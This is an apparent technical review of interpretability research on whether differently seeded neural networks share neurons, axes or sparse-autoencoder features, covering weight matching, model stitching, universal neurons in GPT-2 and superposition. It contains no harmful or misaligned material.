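In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks without reordering their units and compared the results with those of weight matching. The table gives the accuracy lost at the halfway point, in percentage points.

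| Network | Dataset | Loss without matching | Loss with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 16 times normal width | MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, 16 times normal width | Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG11, 16 times normal width | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet20, 32 times normal width | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The table shows that matching is unnecessary at these widths, but not that it is harmful, because the larger losses with matching vary by several points between mergers. Shuffling the units at random before averaging also left accuracy high.

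Ito and colleagues explain this by the small number of units that are active in each network. In a very wide layer, most units barely respond to anything, and the active units of two networks rarely occupy the same positions. In addition, each network's weights nearly cancel the other network's responses. The merged network then contains both originals side by side. Layer ℓ of the merged network outputs roughly

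(1/2)^ℓ × (output of the first network + output of the second),

so its final prediction is that of an ensemble, which averages the two networks' outputs.

The |x| example works the same way. Suppose two networks each have four units. The first uses only its first two units, to compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The second uses only its last two, to compute |x| as 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. Averaging all their weights and biases gives a network that outputs |x|/2 + 1/4 on that range. This is |x| apart from scale and a constant, even though averaging never combined a unit in one network with a counterpart in the other.

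The explanation depends on strong weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. When Ito and colleagues reduced the penalty from 0.003 to 0.0001, the active units overlapped more and large barriers returned. Brown and colleagues used the training setup from *REPAIR*, where the penalty for ResNet20 was also 0.0001, yet the barrier between their unmatched networks fell as the networks got wider. The two explanations, neither of which requires shared neurons, may therefore apply to different networks. Differences in how the studies handled batch normalisation could also matter.

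If networks share a common basis, each should also have a single order of units that suits all the others. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), earlier evidence supports only the weaker claim that each pair of networks has some order that works for that pair. The paper finds that barriers among three networks fall with width. Csiszárik and colleagues matched two wide networks to a third and could then merge the two directly. But wide networks can merge even when their units match poorly, so these results are limited evidence of a common basis.

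### Stitching one network to another

Stitching keeps the weights of both networks intact. It feeds the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another, through a small trainable joint. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it further. If B supplies the early layers and A the later ones, the stitched network computes

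A's later layers(s(B's early layers(x))),

where only the joint s is trainable. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus A's original error.

The type of joint determines which differences the test can detect. For convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a 1 × 1 convolution, which takes weighted sums of channels, like Li and colleagues' mapping layer. Such a joint can undo any reordering or rotation and discard information that A doesn't use. If B's layer contained 1,000 extra units of pure noise, the joint could give them zero weight, so the stitched network would work as before even though CKA would fall.

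Stitching together ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. Replacing B's early layers with those of an untrained network raised it much more, especially when many layers were replaced, so the stitching layer did not learn the task by itself. Networks trained from different seeds seem to share most of the information that the later layers need, in a form that a linear map can convert. Like a high linear score, this is evidence only about subspaces, not individual neurons.

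Even that conclusion may be too strong. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitches between small ResNets can reach high accuracy when the sending layer comes much later in its network than the receiving layer does in its own, even though the receiving layer normally takes much less processed input. They suggest that the stitch produces responses that differ from those the receiving network would have had but lead to the same answers. If so, a small penalty means only that A's later layers can use what B supplies, which is a weaker claim than that the two networks share a span.

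An identity joint is much stricter because it passes each unit's response unchanged to the unit in the same position in the other network, so it cannot correct a rotation or even a different order of units. After matching units, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched ResNet20 networks of 32 times normal width with an identity joint at every layer they tried and kept high accuracy. A permutation alone can therefore convert one network's responses into a form that the other can use.

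That is the best evidence from these interventions that wide networks share axes, but it doesn't show that individual neurons are the same. As in the calculation above, the next layer can recover a signal from many units even if each one matches poorly. A stronger test would randomly rotate B's responses before matching its units again. If identity stitching then failed, that would show that the original axes matter for compatibility between the networks as well as within each one.

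### Giving two networks the same early layers

Brown and colleagues also tried to make two networks learn the same axes. They trained one network, copied its early blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. They used ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 and vision transformers on ImageNet. Sharing only two blocks sharply raised the correlation between matched units and improved identity stitching.

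The frozen layers match perfectly by construction, so only the layers after them are evidence about convergence. The better stitching suggests that those layers also agreed more. A possible reason is that both designs have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output and so carry the early layers' axes forward. Brown and colleagues tested one version of this idea by removing the nonlinearity that follows each skip connection in ResNet20. The results barely changed, so a purely linear path does not explain why the axes agree. But both versions had skip connections, which could still be responsible.

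In this experiment, widening ResNet20 to four and eight times its normal width improved identity stitching but had little effect on the correlations, much as in the averaging experiments.

Similarly, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that networks which share a short initial period of training can have their weights averaged without a loss barrier. Both results fit the idea that a network's axes depend partly on chance events early in training or in its early layers. These events differ between seeds, so each network can end up with axes that it needs but the others lack.

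### Does training make units match better or worse?

Brown and colleagues found that untrained pairs of ResNet20s matched better than trained pairs at all but the narrowest widths, which seems to count strongly against convergence. Kapoor and colleagues found the reverse in their networks, which seems to count in favor of it, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Brown and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues |
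|---|---|---|
| Measure | Written as a covariance, described as a correlation | Pearson correlation |
| Layers | One average over all layers | Each layer separately |
| Networks | ResNet20 at 1 to 32 times normal width | ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 |
| Images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet and CIFAR-100 |

The difference in measure matters only if Brown and colleagues used raw covariances, because training could then lower the score just by shrinking the responses. They probably standardised the units first, which would make the two measures the same. They describe a score near 1 as a close match, and *REPAIR*, whose setup they followed, uses correlations.

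Averaging over layers could hide some agreement, because the gains from training in Kapoor and colleagues' networks came mainly in the deeper layers, and including many early layers would shrink the average gain. But the average would turn negative only if losses in some layers outweighed gains in others, and nothing in Kapoor and colleagues' results suggests losses that large. Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain the conflict, unless the deeper layers of ResNet20 behave differently.

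Width may explain more, because the untrained units of two seeds are random draws from the same distribution. As a layer gets wider, each unit has more candidates to match, and some will be close by chance. These chance matches are closer when the responses vary along few dimensions. If two networks each had 100 units pointing in random directions in a plane, the best matching would give an average correlation above 0.9, compared with less than 0.3 in 100 dimensions. Training may spread a layer's responses over more dimensions and so lower the score, even if the networks start learning some of the same units.

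This fits the reversal at narrow widths, where trained pairs did match better. But the number of channels can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet20 at eight times its normal width has 512 channels in its final block, as many as ResNet18, one of the networks in which Kapoor and colleagues found the opposite. Width relative to the difficulty of the task could still matter, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and a wide network has many ways to separate them. However, Kapoor and colleagues also found that training makes deeper layers more alike on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size, although they describe this result for the Procrustes score rather than for matched units.

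The untrained networks may also have differed. Brown and colleagues recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics in all their experiments, which changes where each ReLU cuts off an untrained unit's responses. Kapoor and colleagues describe no such step. They also recorded only the centre of each channel, but this is a less likely cause, since a randomly chosen position gave almost the same scores.

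A random rotation is a better baseline than an untrained pair for deciding whether trained networks share axes, because an untrained pair also differs from a trained one in geometry. A trained pair can score below an untrained pair and still score above its own rotated version, so Brown and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the rotation tests. The disagreement over whether training improves the match remains unexplained. Resolving it would take layer-by-layer correlations for trained, untrained and rotated copies of the same networks, at several widths and on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

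## Neuron matching in transformers and language models

Most of the evidence for shared axes comes from convolutional image classifiers. When Kapoor and colleagues ran the same rotation test on vision transformers, rotation barely changed the match between networks trained from two seeds, as the arbitrary basis hypothesis predicts. But they tested the residual stream, where the architecture gives individual axes no special role. Language models trained from different seeds share some neurons outside the residual stream, although only a few percent pass the usual cutoff.

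### Two sets of axes in one transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps one vector per token. These vectors form the residual stream. Each block of the transformer adds to them through attention, which moves information between tokens, and through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the MLP as

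MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

where x is a normalised vector from the stream and σ is a nonlinearity that acts on each hidden unit separately. W_in reads from the stream and W_out writes to it. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the stream has 768 coordinates and each of the 12 MLPs has 3,072 hidden units.

We can rotate the stream without changing what the model computes. *ARO* (2026) describes the exact symmetry for transformers that use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation R leaves that number unchanged, so normalising and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then normalising. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ, the hidden units receive

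(W_in Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_in x,

exactly as before. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and therefore depends slightly on the axes.

The hidden units of an MLP can't be rotated freely without changing what the network computes, because they pass through a nonlinearity. In GPT-2 this is GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The hidden units therefore form a privileged basis, and networks trained from two seeds might converge on the same one. In the residual stream, any agreement between axes would have to come from the training procedure or from the small effect of LayerNorm.

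### Comparing residual streams

Kapoor and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 vision transformers on ImageNet from different seeds. They compared the vectors of the class token, an extra token that gathers information from the image patches for classification. Procrustes and linear scores were close to each other, as in convolutional networks. The permutation scores before and after a random rotation were statistically indistinguishable.

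They suggest two reasons. Vision transformers use GELU, whose outputs can be slightly negative, so the argument that non-negative responses rule out rotations no longer applies. The layer before the output also often has no nonlinearity. The missing nonlinearity is the better explanation, and it applies at every depth because the class token's vector is part of the residual stream. GELU alone doesn't prevent neurons from matching, since GPT-2's MLPs use it and some of their neurons match closely.

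An average score could also miss agreement on a few axes. If 10 of the stream's 768 coordinates matched perfectly and the rest matched no better than rotated ones, the average would rise by at most 0.013. The result is therefore stronger evidence against widespread sharing of axes than against the sharing of a few.

Kapoor and colleagues compared whole-sentence vectors from differently seeded training runs of Pythia-160m, an open language model built for research. The linear and Procrustes scores were nearly identical, and the permutation score was lower. The researchers report no rotation test for these models, so the permutation score doesn't show whether the axes agree. As in the image classifiers, most of the shared geometry formed early. The Procrustes score peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens of training and then levelled off or declined slightly, although the models kept improving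 at predicting text up to 300 billion tokens.

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, which compared ELMo, BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, most of which are transformers. They treated each coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron, found its highest correlation with any neuron in another layer, and averaged these correlations over the layer. The averages were high between layers of the same model but low between layers of different models. Similarity between models was substantial when measured with CKA, which ignores rotations, and highest when they predicted one model's neurons from weighted sums of another's.

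In a transformer, these coordinates belong to the residual stream. All layers of one model read from and write to the same running sum, which favors a common set of axes, while another model's stream can be rotated relative to it. That would explain why individual neurons recur within a model but not across models. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the seed, because the models also differ in architecture, training objective and data.

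*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) compared two 125-million-parameter models with GPT-2's design that differed only in their seed. Oskin first aligned their read-outs, the matrices that turn the final stream vector into predictions of the next token. In the middle layers, the directions that represented the same concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions. If the two streams had differed only in the order of their coordinates, the map that aligned the read-outs would have aligned the concepts too.

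He also tested whether the middle of the network needs a particular set of directions. He inserted 13 fixed rotations partway through the network across 25 training runs, and the resulting models were equally good. He also added a term to the training objective that pulled the middle layers towards a randomly drawn basis. The models adopted that basis and performed as well as before. The seed comparison involves only one pair of models, but these interventions support its conclusion that the task does not determine the orientation of the middle layers.

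### Axes that come from the optimizer

Training can still make some of the residual stream's axes differ from other directions. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues found extreme values along some axes and suspected that the Adam optimizer caused them. They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. If features point in random directions, the entries of a stream vector should look like draws from a normal distribution and have a kurtosis of about 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the coordinates.

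They first replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that treats all directions alike. The extreme values remained, so LayerNorm was not the cause. They then trained models with fixed rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When every layer used the same rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the stream but reappeared in the coordinates the layers used to compute. When each read from and write to the stream had its own rotation, only small traces of the extreme values remained. Apparently, the layers must share a set of coordinates for the extreme values to build up.

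Adam could provide that common set because it scales the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. Ordinary gradient descent moves them in the ratio 3 to 1, but Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradients become 2.83 and 1.41, and Adam again moves equally along both axes, which in the original coordinates changes only the first weight. Gradient descent takes the same step in either coordinate system.

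Caples and Neuhaus tested the explanation directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam. It stayed near zero with gradient descent, even though that model reached the same loss after about 16 times as many steps. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the special axes at this scale.

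The coordinate axes an optimizer works in can also affect what a network learns. An attention head's attention pattern depends on two weight matrices only through their product, so rotating both matrices together leaves the function unchanged. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by such rotations. The two copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, their matrix products differed by 56% relative to the products' size.

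None of this makes two seeds share axes. Singh shows that Adam is sensitive to rotations but behaves the same when the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped. Adam therefore treats all coordinates alike, and the random initial weights must determine which ones stand out. Two seeds could still agree up to reordering if their outlying coordinates carried the same signals, but Elhage and colleagues did not compare seeds.

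Kapoor and colleagues' average score could easily miss agreement on so few coordinates. De Varda and colleagues found some advantage for the original axes of language models over rotated ones, so the result for vision transformers may not hold for language models.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

The hidden units of the MLPs are a better place to look for shared neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT2-small models and five GPT2-medium models, each trained from a different seed. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of varied text, then used semi-matching to find, for every hidden unit in one model, the best counterpart in any layer of each of the other four models of the same size.

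Some high correlations will occur by chance among so many candidates. As a baseline, they mixed each layer's units with a random matrix, which approximates a rotation, and again took the best correlation. They then defined a neuron's excess correlation as

average over the other four models of (best correlation − best correlation after mixing),

and called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The neurons that did well against one seed usually did well against all of them. Among universal neurons, the best correlation in the most favourable seed was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least favourable.

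The cutoff is much stricter than the raw correlation of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used in 2015. A neuron with a baseline of 0.2 needs an average best correlation above 0.7 to qualify. A neuron with a baseline above 0.5 can never qualify, even if every other model contains an exact copy, because no correlation exceeds 1. This could exclude neurons that follow a strong signal common to much of their layer. The 1.3% therefore can't be compared directly with the roughly one third of convolutional units that passed the 2015 cutoff.

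Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The study used 5 million tokens to compare five seeds of GPT2-small during training, and applied the cutoff to each pair of models separately instead of first averaging over four models.

| Models | Required excess correlation | Share of neurons that qualify |
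|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium (Gurnee and colleagues) | 0.5 | 1.3% |
| Pythia-160M (Gurnee and colleagues) | 0.5 | 1.3% |
| GPT2-small (Gurnee and colleagues) | 0.5 | 4.2% |
| GPT2-small after 300,000 steps (Nandan and colleagues) | 0.4 | 11.3% |
| GPT2-small after 300,000 steps (Nandan and colleagues) | 0.5 | 5.7% |
| GPT2-small after 300,000 steps (Nandan and colleagues) | 0.6 | 2.4% |

Lowering the cutoff by 0.1 doubles the share of neurons counted as universal, and raising it by 0.1 more than halves it. These figures show no obvious gap between universal neurons and the rest, so "1 to 5% of neurons are universal" describes only how many pass one cutoff, and the others may still be partly similar across models.

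### What the shared neurons respond to

Universal neurons in GPT-2 tend to be easy to interpret. Many respond to a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, Gurnee and colleagues found a universal neuron that fires on the letter itself and, less strongly, on tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to features of the previous token, such as whether it contains a comma, to a token's position in the text, or to topics such as places in Canada. Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally respond strongly. The responses of non-universal neurons tend to be roughly normally distributed, as one would expect from a mixture of many signals.

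The number of universal neurons overstates the number of shared features, because many of these neurons respond to nearly the same thing. For instance, GPT2-medium has 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Few of the near-duplicates have the same weights, which suggests that they either differ on rare inputs or jointly reduce errors. Two networks trained from different seeds can therefore represent the same content with different numbers of neurons, as in the 2015 example of green-object units.

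Gurnee and colleagues also studied how neurons affect the model's predictions. From about halfway through the network, neurons that raise the probability of a related group of tokens become more common. Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of such a group become more common. The same sequence appeared in all five GPT2-medium models. The models therefore have similar kinds of neurons at similar depths, but this doesn't require any particular neuron in one model to have a counterpart in another.

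Nandan and colleagues ran a test on GPT2-small similar to the removal test that Li and colleagues proposed in 2015. Setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing the non-universal neurons had little effect. This result is hard to believe if they zeroed all the non-universal neurons, which make up about 94% of the total. They do not describe equalising the sizes of the two groups.

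Much of the effect also came from the first layer, where removing universal neurons did far more damage than in other layers. Neurons that recognise particular words are common there, and later layers may depend on them heavily. The experiment suggests that some shared early neurons are important, but it is weak evidence that networks can do without unmatched neurons.

Most universal neurons persist once they appear. Over 80% of those present at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and over 90% were in the last two layers. The share of neurons that were universal grew from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.6% after 200,000 and 5.7% after 300,000. Much of the matching had therefore happened by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training.

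### Matched neurons in larger models

These two studies of GPT-2 only cover models with up to a few hundred million parameters. Gurnee and colleagues note that training several large models that differ only in their seed is expensive. They wondered whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow, because GPT2-medium had a smaller share of them than GPT2-small. But Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT2-small and had the same share as GPT2-medium, so size alone can't explain the difference.

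*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, published in June 2026, gives better evidence about the effect of model size but compares different model families instead of different seeds. It pairs models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Because the families split text into tokens differently, the researchers averaged responses over stretches of text between token boundaries that both models share. They kept a pair of hidden units only if each was the other's most correlated counterpart, and called these units Rosetta neurons.

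The number of Rosetta neurons, M, grew with the number of neurons in the model, N, as

M = c·Nᵅ,

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from roughly 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a fiftyfold increase. Over that range, these exponents give about 7 to 15 times as many matched neurons, but reduce their share of the total by a factor of three to seven. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters followed a similar pattern.

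The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so even two loosely similar neurons can count as a pair. Two controls suggest that chance matches are rare. Untrained networks produced few pairs. When the researchers shuffled one trained model's responses so that they no longer matched the other model's inputs, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, and this number did not rise steadily with size. Allowing more than one nearest neighbour per neuron raised the number of pairs but barely changed the exponent.

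In the Pythia models, the researchers compared each neuron's output weights with the directions that represent individual tokens. The matched "Rosetta" neurons acted on narrower groups of tokens in larger models, while the other neurons showed little selectivity at any size. Rosetta neurons also responded more often to code and mathematics as model size increased. Ranking functions by the activity of a single Rosetta neuron picked out nearly all the JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages.

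The paper explains the pattern as competition for a limited number of neurons. Suppose the r-th most important feature has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1, and let sᵣ measure how cleanly one neuron isolates it. The network chooses the values of sᵣ that maximise

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that separating a feature further brings diminishing returns. At the optimum, 1 + sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β for features more important than some rank r₀, and sᵣ = 0 for the rest. Adding up the sᵣ shows that the budget is proportional to r₀^β, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). If β = 2, for instance, a network with four times as many neurons isolates about twice as many features.

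This explains both trends, since features that were already isolated become cleaner as N grows while the rest remain mixed. The paper assumes that features isolated in single neurons recur across networks and that networks mix the others differently. It does not measure β independently, so the fitted exponents alone can't confirm the theory. The Pythia models also all had the same amount of training data, so the larger ones had less data per neuron, which might contribute to the falling share.

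### What a low share of matched neurons means

Two networks can represent the same features even if few of their neurons match. Their neurons can mix those features in different ways and so correlate weakly, even when they span the same subspace. Superposition makes such mixtures likely.

An MLP's hidden layer is wider than the residual stream, which also allows hidden units to differ between networks. In GPT2-small, each MLP maps 3,072 hidden units to a stream with 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activity have no effect on the stream. Two MLPs could differ in those dimensions and still add the same vector to the stream, so their hidden units may match poorly even when their outputs agree closely.

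The matches that pass are good evidence of shared neurons because they beat a rotated baseline by a wide margin and recur across several seeds. They show that the axes of these MLPs partly converge. But findings about a randomly chosen neuron will often not carry over to another seed, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. Researchers can instead compare networks using sparse autoencoders, which try to separate overlapping features.

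## Comparing sparse features instead of neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in a layer, such as whether a text is in French. Two networks could share many features even if those directions don't line up with individual neurons and the networks' neurons span different subspaces. Researchers look for features with sparse autoencoders, but two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network often find partly different features.

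### Three features in two units

Suppose two networks each represent the same three features with two units. They can do this through superposition, which gives the features overlapping directions. The features have equal variance, and each is active rarely and independently of the others. The table shows the units' responses, before any nonlinearity, when a single feature is active with strength 1.

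| Active feature | Network A (a₁, a₂) | Network B (b₁, b₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |

In network A, ReLU(a₁), ReLU(a₂) and ReLU(−a₁) recover features 1, 2 and 3. Recovery fails only in the rare case that features 1 and 3 are active together and partly cancel. Network B works the same way, except that features 1 and 2 share a unit.

The networks have identical features, but their units match poorly. In the best one-to-one matching, a₁ and b₁ correlate at 0.5 and a₂ and b₂ don't correlate at all, so the permutation score is 0.25. The spans also differ, since a linear map from A's units explains only 75% of the variance of b₁ and 50% of the variance of b₂. Linear CKA is 0.60.

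*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* tests whether separating the features removes this effect. In small networks, matching and regression scores typically rose when features from sparse autoencoders replaced the units. Regression scores rose similarly between larger vision networks, and between such networks and brains.

### Extracting features and pairing them across networks

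A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the activations:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping most entries of z at zero. One common design enforces this sparsity with a ReLU and an L1 penalty on z. Another, called TopK, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

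If two SAEs describe the same network, researchers can pair their features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This doesn't work directly for two different networks, because their axes may not correspond. In the example above, ideal SAEs for A and B have the same three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Pairing by direction gives a perfect score but matches feature 2 of one network with feature 3 of the other.

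*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across* (2024) avoids that mistake by pairing the features of different language models according to how strongly their activations correlate. It finds that the paired features have highly similar spatial relations in both models, using measures that rotation doesn't affect.

### How superposition lowers similarity scores

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated how much superposition can lower the usual scores. They model a layer as y = Az, where z lists the strengths of n features, y lists the responses of m units, and m is smaller than n. The similarity of inputs i and j in that layer is then

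yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀAᵀAzⱼ = zᵢᵀGzⱼ,

where G = AᵀA records how much each pair of feature directions overlaps. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then with enough inputs the similarity of two networks is

CKA ≈ Tr(G₁G₂) / √(Tr(G₁²) Tr(G₂²)).

The score depends on how the networks arrange their features, even when the features are the same. If two networks with m units and n features each arrange them randomly and independently, the expected score is about m/(m + n), which is close to m/n when there are many more features than units. Two networks of 100 units that hold the same 1,000 features would score about 0.09, and a linear map from one to the other would explain only about 10% of the variance.

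The features can still be recoverable despite the low score. According to compressed sensing theory, a layer needs on the order of k ln(n/k) units if only k of its n features are active at a time. For 8 active features out of 1,000, that is about 39 units, up to a constant factor.

Superposition can also reverse similarity rankings, so that networks sharing fewer features score higher. By the same calculation, two 300-unit networks that share 70% of their 1,000 features would score about 0.16, higher than the 100-unit networks that share all 1,000. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

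They also trained pairs of encoders and decoders from different seeds on known features. As compression increased, the similarity of the raw activations fell, but the similarity based on recovered features stayed near 1 until there were too few units to recover the features. SAEs given only the activations recovered much, but not all, of the lost similarity.

The last test covered 630 pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained vision models. For each pair, Liu and colleagues compared how well a linear map predicted one layer from the other's raw activations and from the other's SAE features. As their theory predicts, the features usually worked better on held-out images.

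However, the comparison favours the SAEs. The two SAEs in each pair were trained jointly, partly to reconstruct each layer from the other's features. They also had twice as many features as the layer had units, and their encoders were nonlinear. It would therefore not be surprising if they outperformed a linear map from the raw activations even without superposition. The models also differed in more than their random seeds.

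The m/n formula assumes that the two arrangements are unrelated, which may not be true for networks with the same design and training data. Liu and colleagues exclude networks with correlated arrangements from the formula and acknowledge that real features often occur together. They also assume in their calculation that the networks share features. The calculation therefore proves that networks can share features and still have low scores, but not that real networks with low scores share features.

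CKA ignores rotations, so if the layers of two networks trained from different seeds are the same up to a rotation, their CKA is 1 even with superposition, even though their individual units may match poorly.

### A rotation that looks random

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether the residual streams of language models trained from different seeds differ only by a rotation. The main experiment used nine Pythia models, each with 70 million parameters and a 512-dimensional residual stream. McCann trained an SAE on one model, applied it to the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean.

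Without correction, the average explained variance at different points in the network ranged from −2.11 to 0.75. It was negative from the third block's output onward, meaning the SAE did worse than predicting the mean. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned each model with the first. With this correction, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The rotations look like random ones. The distance between a rotation R and the identity I, which leaves everything in place, satisfies

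‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·Tr(R),

where d is the number of dimensions. The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so in 512 dimensions the expected distance is √1024 = 32. The average distance across the Pythia models was 31.99. The rotations' eigenvalues also had the distribution one would expect from random rotations.

Neither result rules out that the models share axes in a different order. A random reordering leaves about one coordinate in place on average, so its distance from the identity is also about 32, and its eigenvalues are also spread almost evenly. The distance from each rotation to the nearest reordering is a more useful check. It was 29.6, only about 7% less than 32, and a random rotation is about as close to its nearest reordering. The residual streams therefore don't share most of their axes, which fits the earlier evidence that nothing in the architecture fixes those axes.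 As with average matching scores, a few shared coordinates would be hard to detect this way.

In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, McCann concludes that models trained from different seeds learn the same features up to a random rotation. The reconstruction scores are weak evidence that the features are the same, because they measure whether the SAE can rebuild the rotated activations but not whether those activations equal the first model's.

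In a control experiment on a much smaller model trained on sequences of brackets, a dictionary explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. It explained 0.976 to 0.990 of the variance in rotated activations from other seeds. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well even when little more than their covariance is shared.

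Comparing when features are active gives better evidence. McCann ran the same SAE on pairs of Pythia models and correlated each feature's activations across the two. Average correlations rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it. Depending on the point in the network, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation. Rotation thus reveals substantial agreement, but many features still respond differently in the two models.

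### Transferring a dictionary between models

These results suggest a way to reuse a dictionary with little compute. One runs both models on the same text, finds the rotation that best aligns their activations, and applies it to the second model's activations before they enter the first model's SAE. Rotating the SAE's encoder and decoder directions the opposite way has the same effect.

Before reusing a feature's label in another model, researchers need to check that the feature is active on the same inputs in both, because good reconstruction alone does not show this. In the three-feature example, A's dictionary reconstructs B's activations perfectly without any rotation, but it indicates feature 3 whenever feature 2 is active. At a correlation of 0.25 to 0.44, a label that fits a feature in one Pythia model may describe it poorly in another.

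Models of different sizes need a more general map, since no rotation connects spaces of unequal dimension. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses affine maps, which are linear maps plus a constant, between models in the same family. The study transferred SAEs from smaller models to larger ones as starting points for further training, which saved half the computation. It also transferred steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. These transfers show that the models have much in common, but they don't require identical features, and neither does successful stitching between image classifiers.

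### Different features from the same network

The main objection to using SAEs for this purpose comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained several SAEs on the activations of one language model, with the same data in the same order, and varied only the SAEs' random starting weights. Any difference between the dictionaries therefore had to come from training the SAEs rather than from the language model.

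Features from two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were paired one to one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. In an MLP of Pythia-160M, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. In an MLP of the larger Llama 3 8B, only 30% of 131,000 features were shared. Across nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE.

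Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description could tell with 87% accuracy which texts activated the feature, but its nearest counterpart in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10. The overlap between SAEs fell as the dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. In the 2026 conference version, Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK SAEs agree less because the TopK function is discontinuous, which may make it easier for training to settle on different solutions.

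These figures limit what a comparison between networks can establish. Suppose the SAEs of two networks share 30% of their features after a suitable rotation. If two SAEs trained on the same network also share 30%, the low overlap is not evidence that the networks differ. A fair test would be to train at least two SAEs on each network and compare the agreement between networks with the agreement within each.

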